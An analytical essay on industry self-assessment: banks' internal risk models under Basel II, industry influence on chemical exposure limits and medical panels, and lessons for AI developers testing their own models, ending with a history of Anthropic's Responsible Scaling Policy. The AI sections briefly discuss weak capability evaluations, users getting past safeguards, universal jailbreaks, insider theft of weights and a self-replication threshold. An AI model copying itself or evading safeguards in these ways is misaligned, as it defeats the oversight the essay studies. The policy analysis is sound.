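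Banks soon learned to exploit the categories. A loan to a blue-chip company required as much capital as a much riskier loan in the same category, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan and earn more interest. They could also package loans and move them off their books. Capital levels across the banking system rose after Basel I but were falling again by the late 1990s.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to make capital follow risk more closely. The banks had the information to do this. They had their borrowers' accounts, years of repayment records and a view of how good each company's managers were, while a supervisor applying Basel I needed to know only the category. The Committee therefore let banks use internal models, their own statistical models of risk, if supervisors approved them. For a company loan, the calculation has four steps:

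1. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year.
2. It estimates how much the borrower would owe at that point and what share of the money the bank would lose. In a simpler version of the approach, regulators supply standard values for these.
3. A formula written by the Committee turns the estimates into a risk weight.
4. The bank multiplies the loan by its risk weight, adds up all its loans, and needs capital of at least 8 percent of the total.

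For example, a 0.38 percent chance of default gives a risk weight of about 65 percent, so an unsecured €100 loan requires about €5.20 of capital. If the chance is really 0.54 percent, the weight should be 76 percent and the capital about €6.10. Smaller banks stayed on a standard approach much like Basel I, which still required €8 for the same loan.

The risk weight rises steeply with the estimated probability of default for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Lowering the estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, but lowering it from 3 percent to 2.5 percent reduces it by only about 8. A bank therefore gains most by underestimating the risk of its safest borrowers. Those estimates are also the hardest to check, because so few safe borrowers default in any year.

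### How large banks won the argument

*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) traces the decision to let banks use internal models to the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for major American and European banks. The IIF began pressing for the change in November 1997, ten months before the Basel Committee announced its review of Basel I. Officials were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists saw "significant hurdles" because the banks' ratings lacked transparency, and two Fed economists found that large American banks' rating systems were far less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. The IIF then lobbied harder, publicly and privately, and by the middle of 2000 every member of the Committee had accepted the idea.

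The IIF learned of the Committee's plans early through personal connections. One of its co-founders had chaired the Committee for eleven years. William McDonough, who chaired it for most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director. Kwak expects an industry's outlook to spread through relationships of this kind. Small banks learned of the plans much later. A vice-president of an American community bank association recalled that the modelling approach was already "set in stone" by the time its members got involved. The central banks of India and China also objected that the rules favoured large banks in rich countries, but the Committee made only minor changes to this part of the agreement after 2001.

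Lall considers the timing decisive. By 2001, regulators and large banks had invested so much in internal models that abandoning them would have been very costly, and legislatures were unlikely to reopen such a technical agreement.

The Committee had promised at the outset that Basel II would at least maintain the overall level of capital and keep competition between banks fair. Its 2006 impact study estimated that banks using the most advanced models would need up to 26.7 percent less capital, while requirements for banks on the standard approach would rise by 1.7 percent. Officials therefore knew before the rules took effect that the new threshold would favour large banks.

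The sequence of events fits both capture and honest persuasion. Committee members changed their minds after a long argument with people who understood the models, which was right if the argument was good. An admission about another part of Basel II supports capture more strongly. A former member described being convinced by the industry that credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, needed less capital because they were easy to sell and had caused smaller losses. The crisis proved this false. "But in good times, it's hard to go against the banks," the former member said.

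*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) used archives and interviews with participants in the Basel II negotiations. It found that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but this did not always give them influence, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. It found that their success depended on a fragile combination of conditions, especially whether businesses disagreed with one another. Young accepts that there were important cases of industry influence. Internal models could be one of them, even if Lall overstates one lobby's influence on the agreement as a whole.

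Lall also describes a case in which regulators had an independent estimate. When the Committee was drafting Basel III after the crisis, the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1 percent by 2015. The Committee and the Financial Stability Board, another international body of financial officials, put the loss at 0.38 percent over five years, about an eighth as much. They then raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 percent to 4.5 percent, and added a buffer that brought the total to 7 percent. Lall regards this as a victory for the banks because economists at the Bank of England later argued for at least twice as much. But a Committee fully controlled by the banks would have been unlikely to more than triple the requirement, counting the buffer.

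### The German loan records

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how well banks' estimates predicted defaults, using the German central bank's register of company loans, which covers lending of at least €1.5 million per borrower. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, only 45, mostly the largest, applied to use internal models, but they accounted for about half the loans.

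Each of the 45 banks switched to internal models one portfolio at a time, over several years, because supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio. From 2008 to 2012, a bank's own estimates could therefore determine the capital requirement for some of its loans while others were still on the standard approach. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, since it needed to show supervisors that its models worked. But a lower estimate reduced the capital requirement only for loans that had already switched.

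| The 45 banks' loans, 2008–2012 | Already using internal models | Still on the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Loan records (one per bank and borrower each year) | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In the first group, the banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults, but about 6,200 occurred. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The estimates were too low in every year, through both a slump and a recovery in the German economy. In the second group, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, as is normal for models built on past data during a recovery.

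The two groups of loans might have differed in ways the banks could not foresee, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of the banks and compared the banks' estimates of the chance that each company would default within a year. One bank's estimates affected its capital requirement because it had switched that portfolio to internal models, while the other bank was still waiting for approval. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

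Banks also underestimated risk most where they had most to gain. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risk than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, where a small drop in estimated risk reduces required capital the most, the average estimate was 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent, almost nine times as high. Honest mistakes would produce some of that gap, because sorting loans by their estimates puts many of the worst underestimates in the lowest group. But honest mistakes should also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and the actual default rate there was still 1.2 times the estimate. Using actual default rates instead of estimates would have increased the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

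Among the banks using internal models, the larger ones underestimated default risk less, which doesn't fit the other results as well. Behn and colleagues suggest that these banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements, such as lowering their estimates of how much they would lose after a default.

### Did the banks know?

The interest rates in the table suggest that they did. Banks charged more on loans they had rated less risky, even on loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its own estimates would have had little reason to do so. But German banks did not report interest rates to the register, so the researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could do this for fewer than 12,000 of the nearly 300,000 records. A bank might also charge more because the borrower has few other lenders to turn to.

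Banks underestimated risk mainly on new loans. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the year before Basel II took effect with loans made in the year after, all of them by then under internal models. By 2010, banks' estimates of the chance of default were too low by about one percentage point more for the newer loans than for the older ones. There is no sign that banks simply rewrote their figures for existing loans, because the estimates did not change significantly when those loans switched to internal models. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had.

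One possible reason is that much of what a bank knows about a company is judgement. A loan officer who doubts a company's managers can leave those doubts out of the file, and the approved model will then produce a lower estimate of risk even if no one has tampered with it.

The low risk estimates could also have arisen without any intent to understate risk. Suppose three banks assess the same company, whose true chance of default is 1 percent, and their models give 0.7, 1 and 1.3 percent. The three estimates are right on average. But the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and wins the business, and only its 0.7 percent estimate enters the records. Economists call this the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues can't rule out this explanation, although it would not explain the higher interest rates.

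The paper does not accuse the banks of fraud, and it says it has no evidence that they had captured their supervisors. The supervisors may have just missed the problem. They had hundreds of models to check, examined them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. Whatever the cause, banks held less capital than the Committee had intended when it designed the formula.

A rule meant to make banking safer also helped the biggest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, grow by taking customers from smaller ones. Internal models were too expensive for small banks, and the 45 banks that adopted them increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. Some borrowers may have benefited from the extra lending, but the study does not weigh that benefit against the added risk.

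### Other banks, other risks

Similar evidence comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks share one loan to one borrower and each makes its own estimate of the risk. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. These banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that the estimates left out information the lenders had. In an earlier version of the study, Plosser and Santos found that banks' average estimates of the chance of default differed by up to one percentage point. A difference that large could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9 percent to 12 percent, without any new capital.

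Banks also use models to estimate the "value at risk" from their trading, a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Basel Committee had proposed a standard formula for trading risk in 1993, but it accepted the banks' models in 1995 after pressure from the IIF, even though the models gave very different results for the same trades in its own tests. Lall recounts that a few years later, Bankers Trust reported losses above its value at risk on five days in a single quarter, when it should have expected fewer than one. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one bank during the Russian debt crisis. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' losses exceeded their reported value at risk more often after their capital had fallen, when they had the strongest reason to report less risk.

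The Committee compared banks' models again in 2013 and found that estimates for the same loans varied widely between banks, according to Behn and colleagues. Variation alone is weaker evidence of bias than the other studies provide. If one bank estimates 1 percent and another 2 percent, at least one is wrong, but the error could just as easily be on the cautious side. However, the low estimates tend to come from the banks that most need them, which suggests bias.

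### What the models did well

Defenders of internal models argue, with good reason, that a bank with safer customers should have a lower capital requirement. They also point out that banks hold different loans, so their average risk weights can differ without any manipulation. But differences in loans do not explain the German and syndicated-loan results, which compare estimates for the same borrower.

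The other argument is that simple formulas are also biased. Under Basel I, banks could weaken the rule by choosing the riskiest loans in each category, without misreporting anything. Returning to simple categories would restore that incentive, and banks are as good at finding gaps in a formula as they are at adjusting a model.

The German data also suggest that the banks had real expertise. The models that supervisors had already approved predicted which borrowers would default better than the models still awaiting approval did. The approved models ranked borrowers well by risk but underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor could in principle have kept the ranking and corrected the level, for instance by scaling up every estimate until total predicted defaults matched actual defaults.

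Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors build the models would solve the problem, because banks that know how a model works can look for borrowers whose risk it underestimates. They think simpler rules with less discretion might work better, and their results give this some support. In the more advanced version of the approach, where banks estimated their losses as well as the chance of default, risk weights tended to be lower and actual losses higher than in the simpler version. However, these were averages for different sets of loans, and the researchers had too little data to confirm the difference with their stricter comparison of loans to the same company.

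### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee let banks keep using internal models for most lending but limited how much they could gain from them. Under its output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100 and the bank's own model puts them at 50, the floor raises the total to 72.5. The capital required, at 8 percent, then rises from 4 to 5.8.

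The floor limits the size of the discount, whether or not the discount is justified. If a bank's loans are risky enough for a figure of 95 but its model gives 75, the bank is above the floor and keeps its undeserved discount. A bank whose loans are safe enough for a figure of 50 still has to hold the extra capital. It also has less reason to lend safely, because once the floor applies, replacing a risky company loan with a safe one in the same standard category no longer reduces its capital requirement.

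The German figures suggest that this weakness matters. The average risk weight was 49 percent for loans under internal models and about 62 percent for the same banks' loans under the standard approach. Because the first figure is about 80 percent of the second, a 72.5 percent floor might have changed nothing for a bank with average loans, even though its estimates were too low. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans and the floor applies to a bank's total. The 2017 agreement also raised the minimum for the estimated chance of default on each loan, which more directly addresses the very low estimates, where the German errors were largest.

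Governments have been slow to apply the floor. The European Union began in January 2025 at 50 percent, moved to 55 percent in 2026, and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain has postponed its version to January 2027. The United States already had a stricter limit. Under a law passed after the crisis, the largest American banks must meet the full standard requirement or the one their models produce, whichever is higher. In 2023 American regulators proposed to end banks' use of internal models for loans. Banks campaigned hard against the wider package, and in September 2024 Michael Barr of the Fed announced that regulators would rewrite it.

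### From loans to AI models

An AI company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position as a bank estimating its own risk. If AI companies behave as the banks did, their estimates should be most biased where a small change benefits them most. For an AI company, that is just below a capability threshold, where releasing a model on time can depend on whether the company judges that it gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker.

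The German case also shows that an approved method can give unreliable results. Supervisors had examined every model, and banks had to use each one for three years before it could count towards their capital requirements. The errors arose after approval, from the loans that banks chose to make and the information they entered. Similarly, an AI regulator could approve a company's test of whether a model can help make biological weapons and still get a misleading result if the testers made little effort to draw out what the model can do.

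A regulator could look for such bias with a comparison like the one syndicated loans allow. Several teams, some employed by the developer and some not, would assess the same AI model separately, and the regulator would check whether the teams with more at stake consistently found less risk. Outsiders would need the same access as the developer's own staff, and the work would take a lot of people. When the European Central Bank set out in 2017 to check the internal models of the banks it supervises, it needed more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

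An output floor would be harder to copy, because it is a percentage of a standard calculation. Banks have had a standard calculation since Basel I. Nobody has an agreed formula that turns an AI model's capabilities into a probability of catastrophe, so there is no standard figure from which to set a floor for a company's own estimate.

The biggest difference is in the record of outcomes. The German study could detect an error of less than one percentage point because it had thousands of defaults to count. If five AI companies each reported a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 when the true figure was 1 in 1,000, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 95 percent. If their reports were correct, it would be 99.5 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the companies had understated the risk tenfold.

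Outsiders can still check parts of the estimate by repeating a company's tests with novices and counting how often users get past its safeguards. These checks don't show how likely someone is to use the model to cause a catastrophe.

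## Workplace exposure limits and medical definitions set by experts with industry ties

Many factory workers breathe in chemicals they handle. Since the 1940s, governments have taken many of their limits on this exposure from a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which despite its name is a private association. In the 1970s, employees of two chemical companies were in charge of the committee's work on some of their own companies' products. The committee also publishes the evidence for each limit, so outsiders could count how many people had fallen ill at exposures it considered safe, much as Behn and colleagues counted defaults on German loans.

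The committee calls each limit a Threshold Limit Value (TLV). ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a TLV as a concentration in air that the committee believes nearly all workers can breathe every day of their careers without harm. The unit for gases is usually parts per million (ppm).

### From a committee's draft to the law

ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances Committee (TLV®-CS) Handbook* (2025) describes how the committee now sets an exposure limit. The heads of a subcommittee assign an author to the chemical. The author drafts a document, normally no longer than ten pages, that describes the key studies and derives a limit from them. If the subcommittee agrees, the full committee votes on whether to publish the draft as a "notice of intended change". The public then has at least one period to comment before the committee votes to adopt the limit,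 change it, withdraw it or leave it open for more comment. The author probably has more influence than any other member, because the other members react to the author's choice of studies.

ACGIH offers these limits as guidelines, but governments turned them into law. After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a one-time shortcut to make nearly all of the 1968 list binding. OSHA adopted nearly all of a newer list in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down those limits in 1992. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden also based their official lists on the committee's values.

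OSHA had an alternative to some of the committee's limits in 1989. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body, presented data indicating that the limits gave too little protection for 98 substances, and it had its own recommended limits for 59 of them. *Implications of OSHA's reliance on TLVs in developing the air contaminants standard* (1991) compares the two sets and finds that OSHA's limit was typically 2.5 times as high as NIOSH's, and 1,000 times as high in the most extreme case. NIOSH chose these substances because it thought their limits were too lax, so the comparison is not representative of the whole list.

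### Company employees and company data

The committee depended on industry from the start. Before 1971 the federal government did not regulate hazards in most workplaces, state agencies had little money, and university researchers relied on companies for funding and access. Herbert Stokinger, the government toxicologist who chaired the committee for many years, wrote in 1969 that the limits "are industry's values" and that companies alone were responsible for producing data on their own products. He also called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic".

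*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) uses the committee's minutes and letters to trace how companies took part in its work. Dow Chemical placed two toxicologists on the committee in 1970, and DuPont placed an industrial hygienist there in 1972. Minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that Theodore Torkelson of Dow and James Morgan of DuPont had primary responsibility for major products of their own companies. They also held two of the four seats on a subcommittee on cancer-causing substances. ACGIH listed them as consultants and stated that they did not officially vote. Castleman and Ziem call this deceptive. It is also a weak defence, because a person who prepares the draft can shape a limit without voting on it.

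Castleman and Ziem also reviewed the published justifications for nearly 600 limits. The committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies for 89 substances, and entirely on it for another 15. Together, these 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the total. Deciding what counted as heavy reliance took judgement, and Castleman and Ziem accept that other experts would have identified a slightly different set of substances. They could not find written copies of most of the unpublished material, partly because companies had sometimes given it to Stokinger by telephone.

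A company can bias an exposure limit with accurate data by choosing which data to send. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 memo in which DuPont stressed the importance of reporting data to ACGIH, particularly where it thought the existing limit was too low. A committee that hears mostly about limits that are too low will tend to raise them.

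Some companies also seem to have believed in stricter limits than they recommended. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and long-standing committee member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often proposed limits far above the levels at which they took action in their own plants. He gave only one example in his letter. He recalled a proposed limit of 100 ppm for ethylene glycol, used in antifreeze, a level that volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or even seconds. The German banks may likewise have believed that some loans were riskier than their official ratings implied, because they charged more interest on loans they had rated as safer.

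The history of the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, includes evidence both for and against industry bias. The committee's limit was 500 ppm. In 1961 Torkelson and two colleagues at Dow published animal tests that found effects at 100 ppm, and they recommended a limit of 50 ppm. A toxicologist at the oil company Esso then urged the committee to adopt that limit, and it proposed to do so. Industry insiders had therefore supplied both the evidence and the argument for a tenfold reduction. But in 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low, and the committee postponed the change after Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience. In 1971 it settled on 200 ppm.

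Three years later it emerged that workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals exposed to 50 ppm had developed the same cancer. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm. The industry met it and soon began growing again. The committee did not reduce its own limit to 5 ppm until 1977.

Relying on company data did not always produce a bad decision. In 1982 the committee raised its limit for trimethyl phosphite from 0.5 to 2 ppm after Mobil reported no eye damage among 179 exposed workers. The study looked only for eye damage, but it described its methods and measured the workers' exposure. Outsiders could check it, because Mobil could still produce it when New Jersey officials asked.

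### Illness at or below the limit

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the committee's own sources. They collected most of the published human studies cited in the 1976 edition of the committee's justifications, and kept those that recorded both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many had suffered the effect the limit was supposed to prevent. This left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. They then did a smaller version for the 1986 edition, using only studies of people exposed at or below the limit.

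| People exposed at or below the limit | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| Share affected | 17% | 14% |
| Share affected by irritants | 53% | 24% |

For 28 substances in the 1976 edition, Roach and Rappaport also compared the committee's reasoning with the findings of the studies it cited. In 21 cases, the studies had reported harm or discomfort below the limit. For example, the committee set the limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 ppm to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but 7 of 12 workers in one cited study had slight bronchitis at lower concentrations. It set the limit for acetaldehyde at 100 ppm to prevent excessive eye irritation, although most of the 12 volunteers in a cited experiment had sore eyes at 50 ppm.

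The overall percentages are less reliable than they look, because half of the studied groups had about ten people or fewer and a sore throat counts the same as lung disease. In the 1986 data, one group of 784 people exposed to quartz dust accounts for half of everyone affected. Without that group, the share of people affected falls from 14 percent to about 9 percent. It is partly a value judgement whether a limit that leaves 9 percent of people affected protects "nearly all workers", and the committee had never specified a percentage. The comparison of 28 substances is stronger evidence because it does not depend on adding up different illnesses.

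### Health or feasibility

Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits mostly reflected what industry had already achieved. If the limits had followed evidence of harm, people exposed to several times the limit should have been affected more often than people exposed to half of it. But in the 1976 data, exposure as a multiple of the limit explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in how many people were affected. Exposures in the cited studies explained much more of the variation between the limits themselves, 26 percent in the 1976 data and 61 percent in the 1986 data. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure the studies reported.

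The limits could match exposures even if the committee considered only health. Companies take more care with a poison than with a mild solvent, so a more dangerous chemical will usually have both a lower limit and lower exposures. Roach and Rappaport's selection of studies also inflates the 1986 figure. They included only exposures at or below the limit, so a chemical with a limit of 1 ppm could not appear in the data with an exposure of 100 ppm, but a chemical with a limit of 1,000 ppm could.

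The committee's own decisions are better evidence that feasibility mattered. In 1957 it raised the limit for lead from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and in later editions of its justifications it noted that many industries had found the old limit difficult to achieve. The committee eventually returned the limit to 0.15.

Early in 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lowering the limit for two lead compounds used as petrol additives, which was 0.075 milligrams for both. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers had close to normal levels of lead in their urine even where the air contained an average of up to 0.121 milligrams of one compound or 0.179 of the other. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise the limits to 0.10 and 0.15. Six months earlier Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert,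 had told Stokinger that he would not risk exposing a group of men to air at the existing limits. Kehoe wanted the committee to drop both limits altogether.

Stokinger openly defended the use of industrial experience. In 1968 he wrote that it could produce "realistic" limits without large safety factors, which he thought led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". He had a point, since a limit that closes factories to prevent a few headaches may be bad for workers too, and American law requires OSHA to consider feasibility. But the committee told users that its limits were about health, so a worker or foreign regulator reading the list could not tell how much protection it had traded for lower costs. The committee was also badly placed to judge what industry could achieve. Its annual budget in the late 1980s was $30,000, mostly for travel to meetings, and industry's own claims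 about feasibility could be wrong. The vinyl chloride industry had met a limit of 1 ppm after claiming that 50 ppm might be too strict.

The committee's defenders answered such criticism in general terms. Ernest Mastromatteo, its chairman in 1988, described the limits as health-based and derived from published science, although 15 of them rested entirely on unpublished company information. Stokinger maintained that in more than 40 years no one had suffered serious harm at or below a limit. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had reduced the limit for benzene from 100 to 10 ppm. In a 1990 editorial quoted in Hamilton's *ACGIH* (1996), the toxicologist Dennis Paustenbach described the early members as people "whose only purpose was to protect workers from disease". That may well be true of many of them, but they could still have set lax limits if companies supplied most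 of their information.

ACGIH had no conflict-of-interest policy for committee members when Castleman and Ziem wrote in 1988. It has since adopted one, and the committee's stated goals now include a balanced, unbiased process and reliance on peer-reviewed research, according to ISHN's *Defining the science of occupational and environmental health*. AIHA's *The TLV Journey* (2016) notes that better data have led the committee to revise many limits, some to a hundredth of the old value. In the 1980s, too, most changes to existing limits were reductions. If the original limits had been too strict as often as they were too lax, increases should have been about as common. But newer studies can also detect subtler harms, so even a fully independent committee might have lowered limits more often than it raised them.

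Thresholds for AI could go wrong in the same way if developers or legislators set the required safeguards at a level that companies have already reached. Every company would then comply, whether or not the safeguards were enough. Researchers could detect this with a version of Roach and Rappaport's test, comparing the safeguards a rule requires with what companies already had in place when it was written, and with how often people get past safeguards of that strength. If the rule closely matches existing practice even though tests show that attackers often succeed, the people who wrote it probably based the threshold on what was feasible, even if they believe otherwise.

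### Who counts as ill

A chemical manufacturer usually benefits from a higher exposure limit, while a drug company often benefits from a lower threshold for diagnosis, because more people then qualify for treatment. If doctors start to treat blood pressure at a level they used to consider normal, millions of people whose health has not changed can become customers.

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined 16 publications in which American expert panels had reviewed the definitions of 14 common conditions. Ten proposed changes that would widen a definition, one proposed narrowing a definition, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Among the 14 panels that disclosed their members' interests, an average of 75 percent of members had financial ties to industry, typically to seven companies each. The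 panel that created the category "pre-hypertension" in 2003 had eleven members. Merck, Novartis and Bristol-Myers Squibb, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had ties to eight of them.

These numbers do not show that the ties caused the wider definitions, and Moynihan and colleagues say their data cannot support that conclusion. They had no comparison group, because only one of the 14 panels reported no relevant ties, and the effect of its proposal was unclear. Panels also had medical reasons for widening definitions, such as more sensitive tests or new evidence of risk. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* points out that early diagnosis of high blood pressure can prompt people to change how they live or start useful medication. The one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in people with kidney disease, had some of the most extensive ties. Fifteen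 of its 17 members had ties, 13 of them to Amgen, which sells a drug for the condition.

None of the panels' 16 publications rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do, such as side effects from unnecessary treatment or the worry of being told one is ill. Fewer than half mentioned possible harms at all. Industry ties might explain this neglect, but so might specialists' experience of treating patients whose disease was caught too late.

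### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, and some of those experts have ties to the companies involved while others do not. This provides the comparison that Moynihan and colleagues lacked. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The results depended on the kind of tie:

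- For members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review, the odds of a vote in its favour were 1.49 times those of members with no ties.
- For members with ties to both that company and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
- For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times as high.

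If members without ties voted for a drug half the time, these odds would mean votes in favour about 60, 54 and 83 percent of the time. Companies may choose advisers who already think well of their products, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind. An earlier analysis of meetings between 2001 and 2004, summarised in RAPS's *Conflicts of interest on FDA's advisory committees*, found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes, and found that excluding the members with conflicts would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

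Research on medical advice more broadly also points to a modest effect. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of guidelines, committee reports and two kinds of article. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 26 percent more likely to recommend the drug or device they discussed. The estimate for guidelines alone was the same size but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that other differences between authors with and without conflicts could explain the association.

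Experts who worked with several companies did not clearly favour any one of them in the FDA study, but that result may not apply to exposure limits. A vote on a drug can help one company at its rivals' expense, so an expert paid by all of them has no obvious side to take, whereas a limit on vinyl chloride affects every manufacturer in the same direction. An AI adviser who consults for all the leading developers might judge fairly between two companies' models and still prefer a threshold that none of them would find expensive.

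## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders found the mistakes of the committee that set chemical limits because it had published its reasons. Anthropic has similarly published its reasons for most of the changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in a changelog. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023.

Insiders make those changes under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose them. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

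### How the 2023 policy worked

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Each level required stronger security and stricter controls on use than the one below. The company promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

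Anthropic had to test a model each time its effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A fourfold increase is smaller than that margin, so a model that had just passed should not have been able to reach that level before the next test.

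The 2023 policy allowed an exception to the promise to pause only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

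| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, required safeguards and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint; longer testing interval; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Research threshold splits in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
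| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause ends; Risk Reports begin |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust gains powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold changes again; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Version 3.4 was still the current one in early November 2026.

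### Version 2.0 and the first year's lapses

Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could copy itself to new computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep running without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster, but the model would no longer automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

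This loosening may well be honest, since Koessler and colleagues expected early capability thresholds to be too strict. But Anthropic published no risk estimate that outsiders could check. The same version added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, so not every change favoured the company.

The change to the testing interval is harder to defend. After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported several lapses, including finishing its latest round of tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer. It then extended the interval from three months to six in Version 2.0 and dropped the fixed buffer. It said it did so because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing, and because nobody could yet confidently predict how large a buffer should be.

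Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily. Still, it responded to each lapse by relaxing the rule it had broken. Missing a three-month deadline by three days suggests that the deadline was tight, but not that the right interval was six months. The change was smaller than it looks, though, because a fourfold increase in effective compute still triggered new tests. The longer interval therefore mattered mainly for improvements made to a model after its main training.

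### Insiders and the security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for the release of Claude Opus 4. The old standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning that Anthropic did not have to be able to stop them from stealing a model. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision to a footnote.

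Anyone can check Anthropic's reasoning because it does not depend on secret data. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns many people having access to a model without its safeguards. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for any question, than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model.

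That argument is incomplete because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if one happens. A single thief could post the stolen model online, giving everyone an unguarded copy.

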